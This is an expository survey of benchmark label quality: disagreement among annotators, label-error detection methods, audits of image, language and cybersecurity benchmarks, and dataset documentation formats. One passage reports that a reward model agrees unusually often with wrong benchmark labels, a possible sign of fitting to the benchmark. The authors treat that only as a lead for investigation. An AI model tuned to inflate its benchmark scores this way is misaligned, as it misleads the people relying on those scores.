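In medicine, discarding disagreement among labellers can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a test of models that identify 419 skin conditions from photographs. Each dermatologist who labelled a photograph ranked the possible diagnoses. The usual way to combine these rankings gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. The condition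 with the most points becomes the ground truth.

For one photograph, five of the six dermatologists included melanoma, a dangerous cancer, in their diagnoses, and four included haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. If tied diagnoses share a rank, haemangioma scores highest, with 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.33. A model that offers three possible diagnoses then counts as correct if one of them is haemangioma, even if it leaves out melanoma.

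Stutz and colleagues replaced the single top diagnosis with many plausible rankings, generated from the dermatologists' lists and an assumed level of trust in the dermatologists. They then counted how often a model's three suggestions included the top diagnosis in these rankings. For this photograph, a model that omitted melanoma scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical method, while a model that included both conditions scored 1 or 0.99.

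At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had substantial uncertainty about the top diagnosis. With trust fixed at a medium level, measured accuracy could vary by up to 4 per cent between the most and least favourable rankings. The standard method typically overestimated performance. Scores dropped sharply when a model's top two or three suggestions had to match the dermatologists' top two or three. This stricter test also changed the order of the four models compared.

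The size of the overestimate depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, and Stutz and colleagues don't identify a single correct level of trust. Their method also can't easily separate doubt caused by the annotators from doubt caused by the photograph. The distinction matters because recruiting or training more dermatologists can reduce mistakes but can't add information that the photograph lacks. The study gives good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure for this task, but weaker reason to adopt any particular replacement.

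The problem is much smaller for some datasets. Stutz and colleagues applied a similar analysis to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, using about 50 human labels per image. Only 178 of its 10,000 test images had a top label that was less than 99 per cent certain, so a majority vote loses little information about the rest.

### One label or several

A team that only wants to know which of two models is more accurate may do better without repeated labels. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, under certain conditions, it is better to spend a fixed budget on one label each for more items than on several labels each for fewer.

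Their result concerns tasks with two possible answers, and an example shows how it works. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, and all the mistakes are independent. The team can afford 300 labels. The chances in the last row use a normal approximation:

| | 300 items, one label each | 100 items, three labels each |
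|---|---|---|
| Test labels that are correct | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected score of the better model | 68% | 73.8% |
| Expected score of the worse model | 62% | 65.8% |
| Chance that the better model wins | 95% | 89% |

Single labels make both models look worse than they are and narrow the gap between them, but with three times as many items, the result depends less on chance. Voting widens the expected gap from 6 points to 7.9, a factor of about 1.3. To make up for having a third as many items, voting would have to widen the gap by a factor of roughly the square root of three, or 1.73. With three annotators, the factor can never exceed 1.5.

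This comparison is only a guide, and the full proof uses the mathematics of very rare events. It covers sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size, and they found no exception when they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer. The proof does not require the models' mistakes to be independent of each other or of the annotators' mistakes, but it has other conditions:

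- Annotators label independently, and each label is more likely to be right than wrong.
- The annotators are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. Otherwise their mistakes could favour the worse model.
- Differences in difficulty between items don't weaken majority votes much more on the items that only the worse model gets right.
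- Finding extra items costs almost nothing.

The last condition often fails in medicine, where each new item may require another patient. A team that needs to know a model's actual accuracy should also collect repeated labels, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time would score only 68 per cent against single labels. Dorner and Hardt leave open whether the result extends to tasks with more than two answers. Voting with fewer labels, where a third person judges an item only if the first two disagree, might also work as well as single labels.

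Dorner and Hardt disagree with Plank only in part. They define the correct label as the one that most of the annotator population would choose, and they assume this definition without defending it. If 40 per cent of annotators consider a comment harmless, Dorner and Hardt's method treats that view as noise. But they also recommend collecting several labels per item for a small sample at the start, to find ambiguities and improve the instructions. Where a dataset already has multiple annotators' labels, they favour releasing all of them. A team could follow both approaches by studying variation on a few hundred items and then buying single labels for the rest.

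The result applies to comparing finished models and may not hold for training them. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added wrong labels to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The more wrong labels they added, the more a model gained from repeated labels compared with new items. But Dorner and Hardt cite research on adapting modern language models in which, at realistic error rates, labelling new items was a better use of the budget than repeating labels.

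### Models as annotators

Teams can also ask a language model to assign labels. Requiring the model to match every recorded label is too strict a test, because a human expert would not match them all either. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a fairer test for general-purpose models that can interpret images. It sets aside one dermatologist's diagnoses and compares the models with that dermatologist. This requires cases that three dermatologists have reviewed. The public dataset contains 716 such cases, and in 318 of them all three dermatologists considered the images good enough to judge.

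The dataset's makers had combined the three dermatologists' diagnoses into a single list without recording who made each one. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses in order of falling confidence, so the researchers used rises in confidence to work out where the next person's list began. Rises alone miss a boundary when the first diagnosis in the next list has the same or lower confidence than the last diagnosis in the previous one. Recording an annotator number with each diagnosis, as Plank recommends, would have made this guesswork unnecessary.

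Even a fair comparison reveals little if the experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split evenly between two diagnoses, for instance, the recorded label is close to a coin toss, and medical knowledge cannot help anyone predict it. Matching an expert's score on such cases therefore does not show that a model is as good as an expert.

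Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, reports results that partly fit this pattern. A specialised skin-condition model and dermatologists each offered up to three diagnoses per case, and the score is the share of cases in which one of them matched the reference label. In the larger of two groups of patients, the dermatologists' lead disappeared as the labelling panel became more divided:

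| Panel of three dermatologists | Larger group: model | Larger group: dermatologists | Smaller group: model | Smaller group: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

In the larger group, the model matched the dermatologists on the divided cases but was 10 points behind on the clear ones, so an evaluator who looked only at the divided cases would miss the gap. In the smaller group, the dermatologists still led by 11 points when the panel was completely divided, though this estimate is imprecise. Expertise can therefore still matter when a panel disagrees, and evaluators should report scores separately for clear and divided cases.

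Using a model to label a test set also creates a problem for Dorner and Hardt's argument, because the labelling model may tend to make the same mistakes as a model under test. Suppose two models disagree on 100 items, and the better one is right on 60 of them. The labelling model resembles the worse one, so it correctly labels only 70 per cent of those 60 items but 95 per cent of the other 40. On average, the better model would score 44 and the worse one 56. A majority vote of five independent people with the same rates of accuracy would put the better model narrowly ahead, at about 50.3 to 49.7. Asking the same language model five times would not help if it repeated the same mistakes.

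## Finding wrong labels in a published test set

A test set and any wrong labels in it can stay in use for years after the labelling is finished. Checking every label again is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that pick out the most suspicious items for people to review. These methods are meant to find *label errors*, which are recorded labels that informed reviewers reject as wrong. Cases where careful people reasonably differ are called human label variation and are not the target.

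### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

If wrong labels lowered every model's score by the same amount, they would not affect which model came first. But a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the recorded label and gains a point for it. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong labels:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 correctly labelled items | 912 | 900 |
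| Right answers on the 50 mislabelled items, which score nothing | 48 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label and score a point | 0 | 20 |
| Published score | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Score with corrected labels | 96.0% | 93.0% |

Model A is truly right on 960 items and model B on 930, yet B has the higher published score. The wrong labels lower A's score by 4.8 percentage points but B's by only 1.0, because B gets credit for 20 wrong answers, which makes up for most of the credit it loses on right ones. This 3.8-point difference is larger than A's true lead of 3.0 points, so the order reverses. Deleting the 50 mislabelled items would also put A back in front, by 96.0 per cent to 94.7.

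A reversal is therefore most likely when two models have similar scores and one of them tends to repeat the annotators' mistakes. A model can learn these mistakes from its training data. If the training images labelled "black-footed ferret" mostly show pet ferrets, as ImageNet's validation images with that label do, a model trained on them will label a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret, and the benchmark will count that answer as correct.

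### Confident learning

*Confident learning* is a statistical method that compares recorded labels with a model's predictions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used it to check ten well-known datasets.

The method needs predictions from a model that was not trained on the same items, because a model trained on them could have memorised their wrong labels. One way to get these predictions is *cross-validation*. The team splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, collects its predictions for the fifth, and repeats this until every part has predictions. For ImageNet, the team could use a public model already trained on the separate training images. Each prediction gives a probability for every category.

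The team then works out how confident the model usually is about each category. Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "tiger" and 100 are labelled "cheetah". The model gives "tiger" an average probability of 0.8 across the photographs labelled "tiger", and "cheetah" an average of 0.7 across those labelled "cheetah". These averages become thresholds, so a photograph counts as a cheetah if the model gives "cheetah" a probability of at least 0.7. A photograph that passes both thresholds counts towards the more probable category. Separate thresholds are useful because a model may give cheetahs lower probabilities in general, and a single high threshold would then miss many of them.

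Counting the confident cases gives a table like this:

| Recorded label | Confident tigers | Confident cheetahs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 57 | 3 |
| Cheetah | 2 | 48 |

Three of the 60 confident cases labelled "tiger" (5 per cent) look like cheetahs, and two of the 50 labelled "cheetah" (4 per cent) look like tigers. The team applies these shares to all 100 photographs with each label and estimates that five "tiger" labels and four "cheetah" labels are wrong. Dividing each estimated count by the total number of photographs gives an estimate of the joint distribution of recorded and true labels, which is how often each combination of the two occurs.

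The team knows from this that about nine of the 200 labels are wrong, but not which ones. To find them, the team calculates each photograph's margin, which is the probability of its recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. A photograph labelled "tiger" with probabilities of 0.20 for "tiger" and 0.75 for "cheetah" has a margin of −0.55. The team sends the nine photographs with the lowest margins to human reviewers.

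The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. Annotators may well confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, and the assumption allows for this. But it also implies that they mislabel a blurred tiger no more often than a clear one, which is unlikely. The model can also be confidently wrong. It flagged a photograph of a runway taken from inside a cockpit, although the label, "aeroplane", was correct. Reviewers are meant to catch such false alarms.

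### Ten datasets in 2021

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with the recorded label, the label the model predicted and examples of both categories. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. The team counted an error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label. For the two largest datasets, they checked a random sample of the flagged items and used it to estimate the total number of errors.

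| Dataset | Contents | Flagged items checked | Errors upheld | Estimated share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images, 10 categories | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny images, 100 categories | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
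| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3 per cent. This is a minimum, because the workers looked only at flagged items. The whole review cost about $1,600.

The 2,916 errors that the workers upheld in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are a mixture:

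- In 1,428 cases, most workers chose the model's label instead of the recorded one.
- In 597 cases, most said that both labels applied.
- In 293 cases, most said that neither did.
- In 598 cases, no answer had a majority.

Where both labels applied, the recorded label was incomplete but not wrong, and where the workers split, the right answer is uncertain. The clearest errors are the 1,721 images for which most workers chose the other label or neither. They make up 3.4 per cent of the benchmark, and all these groups together make up 5.8 per cent.

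The method also missed many errors. More careful reviewers, who spent 67 seconds on each image instead of five, examined a sample of 1,000 images that the method had not flagged and found problems in 16 per cent of them. Since about 89 per cent of ImageNet's images were unflagged, the overall error rate is roughly:

(0.11 × 54%) + (0.89 × 16%) = 6% + 14% = 20%

More than half of the problems among the unflagged images were again cases where both labels applied. Volkov and colleagues later judged that about 12 per cent of the labels in the same benchmark were incorrect. Much of the variation in published error rates for ImageNet probably comes from different definitions of an error.

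Showing reviewers the model's preferred label can also influence them. On the same flagged images, the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the model's label 24.7 per cent of the time and the careful reviewers 17.7 per cent, because the careful reviewers more often rejected both that label and the recorded one. One image had the recorded label "tick", and the model proposed "scorpion". The animal was a camel spider, which is neither, and the workers got it wrong, so some of the "corrected" labels are also wrong.

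### Did the errors change any rankings?

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models on ImageNet's original labels and again after correcting or removing the errors they had found. At ImageNet's actual error rate, the ranking was essentially the same both times. This agrees with the evidence that rankings on image benchmarks are more stable than accuracy figures.

The models' ranking changed when they were scored only on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. NASNet-large, a large model, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, moved from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning systematic labelling mistakes, as model B does in the example above, though they leave the cause open.

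There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. A model called ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the corrections, so models that make similar predictions may have had an advantage. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because two public versions of ResNet-50 came second and 28th on the corrected labels.

To see when the overall ranking would flip, the team removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled images in the test set. That share was 2.9 per cent at the start, after the team had set aside images with no agreed label. When it reached about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The share had tripled, and the team had to discard more than two thirds of the correctly labelled images to get there, though the paper's abstract describes the increase as "just 6%". The experiment is a fair warning to companies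 whose data may be much messier than ImageNet, but it does not show that ImageNet had been ranking these models in the wrong order.

### Item response theory

Confident learning relies on one model's predictions, but popular benchmarks now have answers from dozens of models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the answers of 114 models from 2023 to 2026 to check 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of several chatbot answers. The other three are multiple-choice tests in mathematics and science.

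Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of who answered which questions correctly to estimate how able each person is and how each question behaves. If the best students in a class get a question "wrong" more often than the weakest students do, the teacher should check the answer key. Land and Bikel look for the same pattern among models, using a formula with four parameters for each item:

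chance of matching the recorded label = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, often by guessing, and the ceiling, *d*, is the chance that a very strong model does. The ceiling should be near 1 if the label is correct and near 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models should nearly always reject a wrong label.

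For an item with two possible answers, with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Model's ability | Chance of a match with a ceiling of 1 | Chance of a match with a ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 56% | 44% |
| 0 (average) | 75% | 25% |
| 1 (strong) | 94% | 6% |

Suppose the weak model matches the recorded label and the other two do not. With a ceiling of 1, the probability of this pattern is 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.0084. With a ceiling of 0, it is 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.31, about 37 times as high, so the label is worth checking.

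Land and Bikel make this comparison with the whole panel of models. For each item, they find the best values of *a*, *b* and *c* twice, with the ceiling fixed first at 1 and then at 0. They then rank the items by how much better the zero ceiling explains the answers. They could have estimated the ceiling instead, but nearly two thirds of those estimates were almost exactly 1, which left no way to rank those items against each other. The estimate could also be misleading, such as 0.73 for one item with a wrong label.

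Land and Bikel have to estimate the models' abilities from the same answers, so wrong labels could distort the estimates. They therefore use only the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, and keep the estimates fixed when they examine every item.

The method can't rank an item that every model answers the same way, because strong and weak models don't differ on it. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 such items. On 27 of them, every model that writes its own answers disagreed with the recorded label. They checked these 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste.

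### How well the ranking works

Leaving out items where the choice was subjective, 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. The method flagged 874 items, those for which the zero ceiling gave the better explanation. Of these, 81 per cent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the unflagged items. But there were more than 18,000 unflagged items, so 3 per cent is roughly 550 items, compared with about 700 among those flagged. By this count, the method found only a little over half of the faulty items.

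Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler method, which did nearly as well at the top of the list. They ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, and 91.5 per cent of the top 200 had wrong labels. A team without a statistician could start with this method. The full method needs a reasonably large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98 per cent with all 114 models to 90 per cent with 29 and 71 per cent with seven. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better.

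All these percentages depend on a language model's judgement. Some 20,000 items were too many to check by hand, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide whether each label was right, after reading other models' arguments for the recorded answer and for the main alternative. The method flags a label when strong models reject it, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model. If strong models share a mistaken belief, the flag and GPT-5.4's decision can both be wrong in the same way.

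GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged. That rules out a direct effect of its own answers, but not an effect of biases it shares with the other models. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors, but sometimes judged a recorded label correct when "subjective" would have been a better verdict. The 95 per cent figure is good evidence that the top of the list is worth checking, but weaker evidence of how many of those labels are wrong.

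GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, illustrates the risk. Land and Bikel assumed its labels were correct, because people outside the field can't reliably judge them, and the method flagged six of its 165 questions. On such questions, weak models tend to guess while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong answer. A wrong label produces the same pattern, so only someone who knows the subject can tell the two apart.

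### Where the errors came from

Many of the errors Land and Bikel found came from the rules used to construct a benchmark. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether models prefer good content to attractive style. Its makers took a good answer and a flawed one, and wrote short and long versions of each. The hardest items pair the short version of the good answer with a long, formatted version of the flawed one. But some short versions left out almost everything. When the request was for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the answer labelled better was a single sentence restating the task, and the one labelled worse contained a working program. The method flagged 32 per cent of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, compared with under 1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems.

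Automatic checks can also produce wrong labels. In one JavaScript task, the code had to return two numbers, but the answer labelled correct returned only the second. It had passed the benchmark's tests because they did not cover that fault.

Other errors came from older datasets. In one calculus problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the task is to find how far the prey travels along its curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer as 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, which tests models as judges of other models' answers, copied that label. Models must now choose between 198.7 and 202.7 metres, which are both wrong. A provenance record for each item would have let a reviewer trace the question directly to the original problem.

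Some items have no single best answer. In one, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if the later hours are both $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The recorded answer is $75, but most models chose $105. In another, two options differ only by a space. Land and Bikel argue that such items may be acceptable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are unsuitable for a test that treats each label as the truth.

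### A model that agrees with the mistakes

Wrong labels can also help reveal models that have become too well adapted to a benchmark. Land and Bikel's panel included six *reward models*, which developers use to score chatbot answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs with 50 wrong labels, that difference would add two percentage points to its score.

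The model may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, since its training data included 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Its developers may also have chosen training data or model versions that happened to raise its benchmark scores. Or it may follow the same flawed rule of thumb as the people or programs that made the labels. Its answers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and its developers have not released the training data. Land and Bikel therefore treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

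### The precision of flags and the error rate

Reports on label errors often include a percentage that is easy to misread. The *precision* of a set of flags is the share of checked flags that reviewers uphold, while a benchmark's *error rate* is the share of all its labels that are wrong, so one can be high while the other is low. In the 2021 study, workers upheld 90 per cent of the flags in AudioSet but only 26 per cent of those in CIFAR-100, although the estimated error rate was four times as high in CIFAR-100.

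A 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks is careful about the distinction. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the recorded one. This produced 1,140 flags, and GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them against authoritative sources such as official vulnerability databases:

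| Verdict | Questions | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer wrong, models right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Recorded answer right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error concerned a packet of internet data with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. Its total length is 52 bytes, but the recorded answer was 60. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 verdicts and agreed with 46.

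Berriche and colleagues say explicitly that the 23.8 per cent figure applies only to the flagged questions. If it applied to all the questions, about 11,600 would have wrong answers. The 238 confirmed errors are only 0.5 per cent of all the questions, but that is not the error rate either, because nobody checked the unflagged ones. For instance, the method never flags a question when most models give the same wrong answer as the one recorded.

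They also found a source of false alarms unrelated to the labels. The software for one benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, which lowered one model's score by 85.9 percentage points because the model had not yet given its answer. An audit that treated blank answers as disagreement would flag thousands of correct labels. Berriche and colleagues avoided this by counting only answers their software could read.

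Auditors can estimate the error rate by also checking a random sample of items. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, did this for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. For each conversation, they found the 15 most similar ones and measured how showing a model one of these, with its recorded choice, changed the model's confidence in the recorded choice for the original. They flagged the 450 most unusual of the 8,552 cases in the test set.

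Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged case with the similar conversation that contradicted it most. It confirmed 191 wrong labels, including some on the similar conversations. In one mislabelled conversation, a person who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive, and the recorded choice was an answer that suggested trying it out first.

The judge rated the label wrong in 31.5 per cent of the flagged cases and 18.4 per cent of the random ones. The random cases better represent the whole test set, and their rate implies nearly 1,600 wrong labels, about eight times as many as the audit confirmed. But this estimate depends heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues had two more models review the flagged cases, all three agreed on only 48 per cent of them, and all three confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors. If the errors in the random cases fell by the same proportion,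 the error rate would be below 4 per cent. The three judges differed mainly in how bad a choice had to be to count as wrong, and there may be no firm standard for deciding that when the labels record preferences.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives a percentage that looks more like an error rate. The models' developers audited 15 sets of Arabic benchmark items and removed 3,634 of the 69,168 items, or 5.3 per cent. They first collected every item that at least one strong model got wrong. Three other AI judges then reviewed these items, and the developers removed only those in which all three found a serious fault. The share removed ranged from 0.6 per cent of a small culture benchmark to 18.2 per cent of a medical one.

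Only about half of the 5.3 per cent are wrong labels; the figure also includes ambiguous questions and faulty answer options. It excludes faults on which the judges disagreed and faults in items where all the strong models gave the recorded answer. The question in one removed item is how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The recorded answer, 130, is right for the 26 letters of English, but the question is now in Arabic, whose alphabet has 28.

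The audit also found an error that appears related to one in Land and Bikel's study. In the English version, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the recorded total for 30 days is 150 when it should be 240. In the Arabic version, two people eat four apples a day between them, which makes 120, but the recorded answer is still 150.

Removing the faulty items raised scores on the medical benchmark by 9.3 percentage points on average and by as much as 14.3. The procedure itself caused part of this rise, because the developers could remove an item only if a strong model had failed it. Two of the AI judges were also among the models the report compares. However, the models' rankings hardly changed, as in the 2021 study of ImageNet.

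The most direct way to estimate an error rate is to have people check a random sample. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check of 12 Icelandic datasets used to test language models. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, graded each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no valid items among 250 from the machine-translated HellaSwag-IS. They found no severely flawed items among 109 from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted.

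These grades cover bad translations as well as wrong answers, so they are not pure label error rates. For example, one set of reading questions gave the Icelandic word for the bird "turkey" as the name of a country, but a model might still guess what the translator meant. The rates are also quite uncertain because the samples are small. WinoGrande-IS had no severe flaws among 109 sampled items, but the true rate of severe flaws could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

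Random checking is a slow way to find errors to repair. If 1 per cent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks 250 random items will find two or three. To both repair a benchmark and estimate its error rate, a team can check the flagged items first, then a random sample of the rest, and combine the two results as in the ImageNet calculation.

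## Writing the documentation

An auditor judging a doubtful label needs to know how the dataset's makers defined the categories and what they did when annotators disagreed. Later users can rarely recover this from the data, so somebody has to write it down. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents for this, which differ in content and intended readers.

### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their version has 50 questions in seven groups, and each group ends with room for other comments.

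| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who paid for the dataset? |
| Composition | 15 | Is it a sample of a larger set, and is the sample representative? |
| Collection process | 11 | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the makers keep the raw data? |
| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
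| Distribution | 6 | What licence applies? |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will the makers correct label errors, and how will users hear about it? |

Eight of the questions on composition and collection apply only to data about people. Gebru and colleagues interpret "about people" broadly, to include any text a person wrote.

The datasheet has two main audiences. It is meant to prompt a dataset's makers to think carefully about their assumptions, the risks and the likely uses, and to give users the facts they need to decide whether the dataset suits their task. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because makers who let a program fill in the form would skip the thinking.

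In a template that Microsoft distributes, Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset makers read every question before they collect any data, then answer each group of questions during the relevant stage. This gives a team time to set up a way for participants to withdraw consent, which one of the questions covers. If the team first reads that question on the day of release, it may be unable to contact the participants.

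Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that could be answered yes or no. They also split up a separate section on law and ethics and moved its questions to the relevant stages of the work, where teams were more likely to answer them. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

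They also wrote datasheets for two older datasets made by other people, which they chose largely for their exemplary documentation. Even so, for one of these, a collection of film reviews, they had to answer some questions by saying that they didn't know.

The form covers labelling in the least detail, grouping it with cleaning and preprocessing in a set of three questions. No question is specifically about the category definitions, the annotators' instructions or how much the annotators agreed. Dataset makers can include this information when they describe the labels, but the form can be completed without it.

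### Other formats

| Format | What it mainly records | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Whose language a dataset contains, and who annotated it | People who build or study language technology |
| Data card | A dataset's origins, the reasons behind it and how to use it, in summary | Product teams and others with mixed expertise |
| Nutrition label | Key facts in short standard modules | People choosing between datasets |
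| Stage-by-stage documents | Decisions made during development, and who was responsible | The makers, their reviewers and auditors |
| Croissant | Files, structure and licence, with optional fields on collection, labelling and limits | Software, and people searching for datasets |

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets of text and speech. A data statement describes the variety of language, the speakers or writers, the annotators and the reasons for choosing the material. These details help a user predict, for example, whether a system trained on one group's English will work on another's. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding the questions a data statement answers to datasheets for language datasets.

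Data cards come from Google, and Gebru and colleagues describe an early one as a lightweight datasheet. The nutrition label is named after the labels on food packaging. People fill in some of its modules and software fills in others. Software can count the missing values in a column, for instance, but only the dataset's makers can explain why they are missing.

In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) treat a dataset as a piece of engineering and borrow their documents from software development. They propose one for each of five stages, with named people responsible for it:

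| Document | Main question | Some of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | What data do we need, and for which uses? | Requirements owner, stakeholders |
| Design document | How will we meet the requirements, and what are we giving up? | Design owner, subject expert |
| Implementation diary | What did we do, why, and what surprised us? | Data creators, labellers |
| Testing report | Does the result meet the requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
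| Maintenance plan | How will we find and fix errors and outdated items? | Maintainer, funder |

Separating requirements from design stops a team from adjusting its aims to fit whatever data is easy to get. If the requirements say that a dataset must represent customers who complain by telephone, a design that uses only emails clearly doesn't meet them. The adversarial tester looks for ways the dataset could cause harm, such as by revealing private details. Hutchinson and colleagues also argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risk of neglecting it.

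Their scheme suits an organisation that can assign an owner to each document. It would be a lot of work for the small teams behind many research datasets, although even two people could keep the diary.

Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a format meant mainly for software to read. It uses JSON-LD, the structured text format that Vonderhaar and colleagues used for image histories, and extends a vocabulary that search engines already read on web pages. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, creator and licence, lists its files, and describes how their contents fit together. For example, it can identify which column of a table holds the text of a complaint and which holds its label. A program can then load the dataset without anyone writing new code.

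The basic format includes little about how people made the labels. A responsible-AI extension adds fields for the collection method and dates, the annotators' instructions and demographics, the number of annotations per item, and how individual judgements became final labels. Other fields cover known biases, limitations, suitable uses and maintenance plans. The extension is more specific about labelling than the original datasheet. However, many of the fields hold ordinary prose, so a program can find every dataset with an entry on annotators but can't check whether the entry is any good.

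### A worked example

Suppose an internet provider releases 5,000 customer complaints, each labelled "billing", "connection", "staff" or "other". It made the dataset to train a model that sends complaints to the right department. Here are two sets of answers that its makers could honestly give:

| Topic | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real customer complaints from 2025. | A random sample of the 61,000 complaints sent through our web form from January to June 2025. We left out telephone complaints, which are about half of the total. |
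| Category definitions | We labelled complaints by topic. | The label records what the customer wants. "My connection failed and I want a refund" is billing. "My connection failed, please fix it" is connection. |
| Annotators | Trained annotators labelled the data. | Six of our call-centre staff did the labelling after two hours of training. Two people labelled each complaint separately. |
| Disagreement | Agreement was high. | The two annotators agreed on 4,400 complaints. Of the other 600, 420 were billing against connection. A supervisor chose the final label, and the file includes both original labels. |
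| Unsuitable uses | Take care when using the data for other purposes. | Do not use the "staff" label to assess employees, because nobody checked whether complaints were justified. No label records urgency. |

A company that wants to sort transcripts of telephone calls would know from the useful answer about the data's source to test the model on calls first. If it had only the weak answer, it would not know whether the dataset included calls.

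The useful definition lets another provider compare the labels with its own departments. If its repair team also handles refunds for faults, it will need to relabel some of the billing complaints. If the documentation said only that complaints were labelled "by topic", the provider would not discover this until customers had reached the wrong people.

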